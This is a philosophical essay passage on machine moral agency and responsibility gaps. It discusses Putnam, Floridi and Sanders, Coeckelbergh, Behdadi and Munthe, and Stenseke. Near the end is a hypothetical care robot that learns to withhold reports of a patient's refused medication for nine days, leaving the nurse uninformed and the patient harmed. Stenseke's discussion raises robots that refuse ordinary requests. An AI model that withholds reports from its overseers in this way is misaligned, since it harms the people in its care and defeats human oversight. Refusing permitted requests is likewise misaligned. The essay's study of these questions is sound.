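If a functionalist and a defender of the standard view can watch a robot pass every test and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, more evidence may not resolve their disagreement. Perhaps no fact about the robot settles the question, and people have to decide whether to call it a moral agent.

### Deciding and discovering

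In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness. He imagines a robot called Oscar who has the same psychology as a human being. Oscar's internal states affect one another and his actions in the way that our beliefs, desires and sensations do, so he is like us in more than behavior. When he looks at a tomato, he goes into a state that plays the same part in him that seeing red plays in us. Putnam calls this state Oscar's "sensation" of red and asks whether we should remove the quotation marks.

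He finds bad arguments on both sides. Some people say that when we laugh at a robot's joke, we are really appreciating its programmer's wit. He answers that if the robot can learn, the programmer didn't invent the joke, only a system that could later produce new ones. Others say that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it. He replies that a surgeon who knew enough might do the same to a criminal, who would not become a monster if he could still learn and change. These arguments assume that robots are artefacts whose designers fixed their behaviour beforehand. If we discovered that superior beings had made us and foreseen everything we say, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

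The arguments that Oscar is conscious are no more successful. Suppose that whenever a person sees red, her brain is in physical state P1, and whenever Oscar "sees" red, his circuits are in a different state, P2. A materialist who says that seeing red just is a physical state could mean P1, which Oscar is never in, or the state of being in either P1 or P2, which he shares with us. Putnam complains that such materialists give him no help in choosing between the two. He concludes that whether Oscar is conscious calls for a decision and not a discovery.

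Moral agency seems to present the same choice, because the agreed examples are all conscious adults, so they can't show whether consciousness belongs among the criteria.

Even if we have to decide what counts as a moral agent, some decisions may be better than others. Suppose the law punishes burglary more severely when the thief breaks into a dwelling, and a thief has broken into a tent. The court may know every fact about the tent and still have to decide whether it is a dwelling. If the law is meant to protect people where they sleep, the court would decide badly by considering only whether the tent had walls. Similarly, to decide well about "moral agent", we would need to know what we want the term for.

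The comparison with the tent may also concede too much. Stenseke writes that we might welcome robots into our moral community that only act as if they feel, or we might refuse to recognize robots that do feel, and exploit them. Both would be errors of fact, which we couldn't make if consciousness were simply up to us. A defender of the standard view can therefore say that Putnam has shown at most that nobody knows how to make the discovery. That seems fair. Whether a robot is conscious may well be a fact that we can't find out, but whether something has to be conscious to be a moral agent looks more like a decision.

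### New criteria

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made such a decision in 2004. Their method depends on what they call levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to observe and which to ignore. Someone buying a used car looks at its price and mileage, while a mechanic looks at the wear on its brakes, and both may describe the same car correctly. Behdadi and Munthe explain that, for Floridi and Sanders, the standard view takes its criteria from too low a level. It includes so much detail about adult human beings that only something very like one can qualify. At a higher level, they find three conditions:

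- Interactivity: the thing responds to its environment by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without such a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

This is much less than philosophers usually mean by autonomy, and Behdadi and Munthe call the condition "independence" to avoid misunderstanding. Anything that meets all three conditions is an agent. It is a moral agent if it can also perform morally qualifiable actions, meaning ones that can cause moral good or evil.

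A care robot that follows a fixed timetable and rules isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent in this sense. A robot that learns when to remind a patient from her past refusals meets all three conditions, and it is also a moral agent because failing to remind her can harm her. But this depends on the level of abstraction. An engineer who can see the learning program might say that the robot's rules never change, because a single fixed program produces every adjustment. Unless there is some reason to prefer one level, the engineer and the patient can give different answers about the same robot without either misusing the method.

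Critics may object that Floridi and Sanders win the argument by redefining its main term. We can test this objection on the adult, the infant and the thermostat, since both sides had agreed about them. Under the new definition, the adult is still a moral agent. The infant appears to be one too, because it responds to its surroundings, moves without prompting, learns, and can scald its brother by pulling on a kettle's lead. An old thermostat is not one, but a modern thermostat that learns when the family is usually out might be, because it could let the house freeze with someone inside. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, reports that Floridi and Sanders accept that dogs can be moral agents. The new concept differs greatly from the old one, so it fits Carnap's requirement of similarity poorly.

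Functionalists can say that counting infants, dogs and learning thermostats as moral agents is harmless, because they separate being a source of good or evil from being responsible for it. Nobody has to blame the infant or the dog. The three do have something in common, since we can try to change what they have learned when they do harm, whereas an old thermostat that sticks only needs a repair. A word for things we can correct in this way might be useful, but "moral agent" is a confusing choice, because most people who ask whether a machine could be a moral agent want to know whether it could do wrong as an adult can. Functionalists can also choose stricter criteria, such as requiring a machine to respond to moral considerations, which a thermostat doesn't do even if it learns a family's habits.

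Floridi and Sanders also argue that a concept of moral agency shouldn't depend on mental states, since we have no guaranteed access to anyone's. Behdadi and Munthe think Linda Johansson's proposal to treat machines as if they had minds weakens this argument, because it lets us keep both the old concept and our usual way of applying it. Some people want a new concept so that we can benefit from machines that make better moral decisions than soldiers or doctors do. Behdadi and Munthe likewise reply that we could do so by treating these machines as if they were moral agents.

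Under the new criteria, neither of the two questions about moral machines has to be answered before the other. A moral machine in the agency sense is one that meets the three conditions and can do good or evil, and such machines already exist. But sceptics will reword their old question and ask whether any machine could be responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders leave this open for machines in general and agree that present machines could not be.

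### Going by appearances

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) points out that people who accept artificial moral agents and people who reject them both assume the question is whether a system has the properties that make something a moral agent. Coeckelbergh starts instead from how machines appear to us. He thinks Floridi and Sanders were right to stop looking for mental states, but that they still claim to know what is really going on inside a machine, which they now describe as the states of a system.

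In ordinary life, Coeckelbergh says, nobody checks whether a colleague has free will before complaining that she missed a meeting. Even a court can't look into a killer's mind, so it reconstructs the crime and tries to imagine how things seemed to the people involved. He introduces the terms "virtual agency" and "virtual responsibility" for the agency and responsibility we ascribe to others because of how they appear. We don't experience a speed bump as an agent, even though it makes us slow down. But if a robot appeared to be conscious, rational and free, he argues, we should treat it as a moral agent and hold it responsible, whether or not it really had these capacities.

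Virtual responsibility calls for virtual blame, and for that it would be enough if the robot appeared unhappy when we scolded it. Coeckelbergh doubts that punishing robots this way would do much good and suggests it might make society less humane.

Coeckelbergh's account of courts is only partly convincing. Courts have to go by appearances, but they treat them as evidence of something else. A jury stops believing a witness who seemed honest if phone records show that he was in another town. Coeckelbergh accepts that some perceptions are more adequate than others, and he could say that phone records are just further appearances. But then a printout of a robot's program is an appearance too. If a judge read it and found that the robot looked sad after every complaint, justified or not, she would probably stop treating its sadness as remorse. She would be examining how the machine works, which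 the turn to appearances was supposed to make unnecessary.

Appearances also depend on the observer. Stenseke distinguishes accounts of moral agency based on capacities from those based on social practices, and gives slavery and misogyny as cases where the two give different answers. Whole societies refused to recognize as moral agents people who evidently had the capacities. Coeckelbergh could say that slaveholders perceived the people they enslaved poorly, but to explain what the slaveholders missed, he would have to mention those people's ability to think and choose, not only how they appeared.

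Stenseke thinks that capacities and practices shape each other. For example, a girl whose parents ask her why she hit her brother gradually becomes able to answer. He thinks our dealings with machines are not yet stable and regular enough to have a similar effect. He also suggests that it may be better for machines to have new kinds of relationship with us than to imitate human ones.

If we follow Coeckelbergh, we don't have to decide whether any machine really is a moral agent. But an engineer who wants a robot to look like one has to know what moral agents are like. Coeckelbergh's ideal is a free, self-conscious and rational being with moral sensitivity and imagination. This is close to the standard view's list of requirements, except that the robot only has to appear to meet them. We therefore still need criteria of moral agency before we can define "moral machine".

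### Asking what machines should take part in

Behdadi and Munthe also recommend giving up the search for criteria. Judging by their review of the debate, its participants often seem to be discussing different things. Some writers say machines can be moral agents without being responsible for anything. Others say machines can be responsible without being moral agents, because holding them responsible would serve a social purpose. Still others prefer their own terms, such as "quasi responsibility" and "surrogate agency". Many who appeal to free will assume that humans have it and ignore the long-running argument about whether it is compatible with determinism.

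Behdadi and Munthe also think the debate exaggerates the importance of consciousness. Most people who say moral agency requires consciousness do so because they think consciousness is necessary for something else, such as rationality, moral competence or responsibility. But we could understand each of these as a disposition to respond in certain ways, and a machine might have such a disposition without experiencing anything. Behdadi and Munthe admit that some notions of moral competence may be exceptions.

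They would therefore ask how far, and in what ways, machines should take part in practices we normally reserve for moral agents. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do and the effects on society of relying on it. They mention Sven Nyholm's proposal that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with, and John Sullins's comparison between robots and working dogs. For more advanced machines, they suggest a comparison with children, whom we hold responsible for more as they grow up.

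We could consider each practice separately for the care robot. A regulator might require the robot to report what it took into account, and allow nurses to correct it when it weighed those factors badly, but forbid its manufacturer to put any of the blame on it. The regulator could defend these rules by their effects on patients and nurses, without using the term "moral agent".

Blame is harder to treat this way than reports and corrections. Many people think it's unfair to blame anyone who has done no wrong, however useful the blame might be. If they are right, we can't decide whether the robot should share the blame until we know whether it can do wrong, so we still have to ask whether it is a moral agent. Someone who thinks good effects justify blame can avoid this problem, but Behdadi and Munthe point out that she must then explain why we shouldn't blame infants whenever it would be useful.

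They also admit to what they call a demarcation problem. Any criterion that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some human beings who belong in it, and any criterion that lets in all the right human beings may also let in machines. Suppose we hold responsible only those who can explain what they did. A chatbot can produce an explanation of almost anything, while a woman who lost her speech after a stroke can't explain what she did, although she may understand it perfectly well. If we require a capacity for remorse instead, we exclude machines that feel nothing, but also some criminals we now send to prison. We could require membership of the human species, but that would let in infants and give no reason for keeping machines out.

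Behdadi and Munthe don't know how serious the problem is. It seems less serious if we don't try to draw one line for every practice. The woman who can't speak could still apologize with a gesture, and a chatbot could answer questions about what it had recommended without anyone expecting it to atone. But the problem remains for punishment, and mistakes about punishment matter more than most.

An engineer or a regulator can do much of their work without settling which comes first, defining "moral machine" or deciding whether machines can be moral agents. Someone who thinks blame has to be deserved still needs to know whether machines can do wrong, but only for blame and similar practices.

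### Building before judging

Stenseke finds another circularity in the question of whether we should want moral machines. He says we need good reasons before we build them, but we can't properly judge whether they are desirable until we have built some.

One reason he discusses is that a moral robot would refuse to help people do wrong. This seems like an advantage if the owner is a burglar, but the same robot might refuse to fetch its owner another beer for health reasons. A car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking could trap someone trying to escape violence. Whether we should want such machines depends on how often they refuse and whether people can overrule them, which we can't learn by analyzing the phrase "moral machine".

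In *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, Stenseke (2022) suggests that what engineers can build and what they ought to build should constrain each other from the start. Philosophers have little influence on engineers when they criticize machines that nobody can build, and engineers who never ask why anyone needs a machine may build one that nobody should want. He also thinks each discipline tends to ruin joint projects in its own way. Computer scientists simplify moral life until a program can deal with it, and philosophers insist on concepts that nobody could turn into instructions. For example, an engineer might measure respect for a patient by counting the refusals that the robot keeps private, and a philosopher might object that nobody can measure respect, which may be true but doesn't help the engineer decide what to build.

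The circle is less serious than it looks. Doctors can't know whether a new drug is worth having until they try it on people, and they shouldn't try it on people without a good reason. So they start with small trials, which need less justification than selling the drug to everyone. Engineers can likewise build one robot and test it with volunteers before anyone has shown that ten thousand should be built. Stenseke accepts that some inventions may be too dangerous even to try, and he doesn't claim that we must always build things before judging them.

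We can apply his remedy to definitions too. An engineer can begin with a rough definition in the sensitivity sense, build a robot that meets it, and revise the definition when the robot does something absurd, such as reporting more refusals on Mondays. This works less well for the agency sense, because the two sides can agree about what a machine does and still disagree about the criteria for agency. Building one might still change somebody's mind about the criteria. A person who accepted Floridi and Sanders's conditions might give them up after noticing that a thermostat met them.

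Engineers might learn more by building a machine with everything the standard view requires, including consciousness. But such a machine might suffer, and Stenseke concludes that artificial systems shouldn't aim to replicate human moral agency. If he is right, we shouldn't build this machine, even though it would do the most to settle whether machines can be moral agents.

### Who answers for the robot

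Suppose a care robot learns that when its patient refuses her tablets in the morning, she usually takes them by the evening. It therefore waits longer and longer before reporting a refusal. Later she refuses every dose for nine days, the robot reports nothing, and she has a stroke. Nobody at the manufacturer wrote a rule about waiting nine days, and the nurse did not know anything was wrong. The patient's daughter wants to know who is responsible.

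*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that we usually hold the operator of an old car or a refrigerator responsible, or sometimes the manufacturer if the machine doesn't work as specified. Neither quite fits this robot, because nobody operated it badly and learning from the patient's behaviour was part of its specification. In a 2004 paper that Behdadi and Munthe quote, Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine's makers and operators can't in principle predict what it will do, we can't hold them responsible for it. If we can't hold the machine responsible either, there is a responsibility gap.

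According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), denying autonomous systems the status of moral agents is commonly acknowledged to leave such a gap. But granting them that status needn't close it, because the daughter could still have no one to blame. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the robot is a source of evil that we don't blame, and if Matthias is right, we can't blame its makers either.

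Floridi and Sanders see an advantage in not having to look for a guilty person when there isn't one. We can retrain or withdraw the robot without pretending that somebody meant harm. But we might stop looking too early. Floridi and Sanders rightly say that a program may be the work of a team that relies on managers' decisions and on components of uncertain origin. That makes it harder to find out who was careless, but doesn't show that nobody was. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility for autonomous systems may become so diffuse that it loses its force.

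Coeckelbergh's proposal helps the daughter more. He says that until somebody builds a machine that appears to be a moral agent, we should blame the users and designers when things go wrong, and they have to show that they are not responsible. The manufacturer would need to explain why it let the robot extend its own silences without limit. But his reason for blaming only people would disappear if robots began to look like moral agents. Since designers decide how robots look and talk, a manufacturer might try to shift the blame to its next model by giving it a more thoughtful voice and a habit of apologizing.

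*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". On this view, the capacity to answer to norms doesn't come in degrees, and systems that work by optimization lack it, so they can't take any responsibility away from people. Designers are responsible for how a system works, the organizations that deploy it for where it is used, and operators for checking what it does. But this depends on a judgment about moral agency that functionalists would dispute.

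We can reach much the same conclusion without deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite. We blame him anyway, because he knew he couldn't predict what it would do. The robot's makers also knew it would learn things nobody had chosen, so they can't excuse themselves just by saying they didn't foresee the nine days.

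The case is harder when everyone took reasonable precautions and the robot still did something terrible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the literature on responsibility gaps between fatalists, who think nothing can close them, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. A deflationist might compare the case to a healthy tree that falls on a car in a storm. The insurer pays, and nobody thinks someone must be guilty. The daughter may feel that this isn't enough, particularly if the robot spoke to her mother every day and seemed to be looking after her.

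The approach that Behdadi and Munthe recommend would let us settle beforehand who has to answer to people harmed by a machine. They discuss a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a person could agree in advance to take responsibility for a machine. If nobody agrees, the responsibility gap seems to remain, but a regulator could refuse to license a robot until somebody did. Behdadi and Munthe see a difficulty if the robot is a moral agent that deserves blame, because nobody can remove another agent's guilt by volunteering to share it. A mother who pays for a window that her grown-up son broke doesn't make him innocent, although the neighbour does get a new window. Similarly, if someone had agreed to take responsibility for a robot, the people it harmed would know whom to ask for an explanation, even if the robot were still to blame.

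An engineer who took Stenseke's advice would have considered all this before the robot went on sale. She knows it can learn to delay its report, so she has to ask how long a delay anyone could justify. If the answer is three days, she can make it report after three days whatever it has learned. If people can't agree on an answer, she has a good reason not to let the robot learn when to report.
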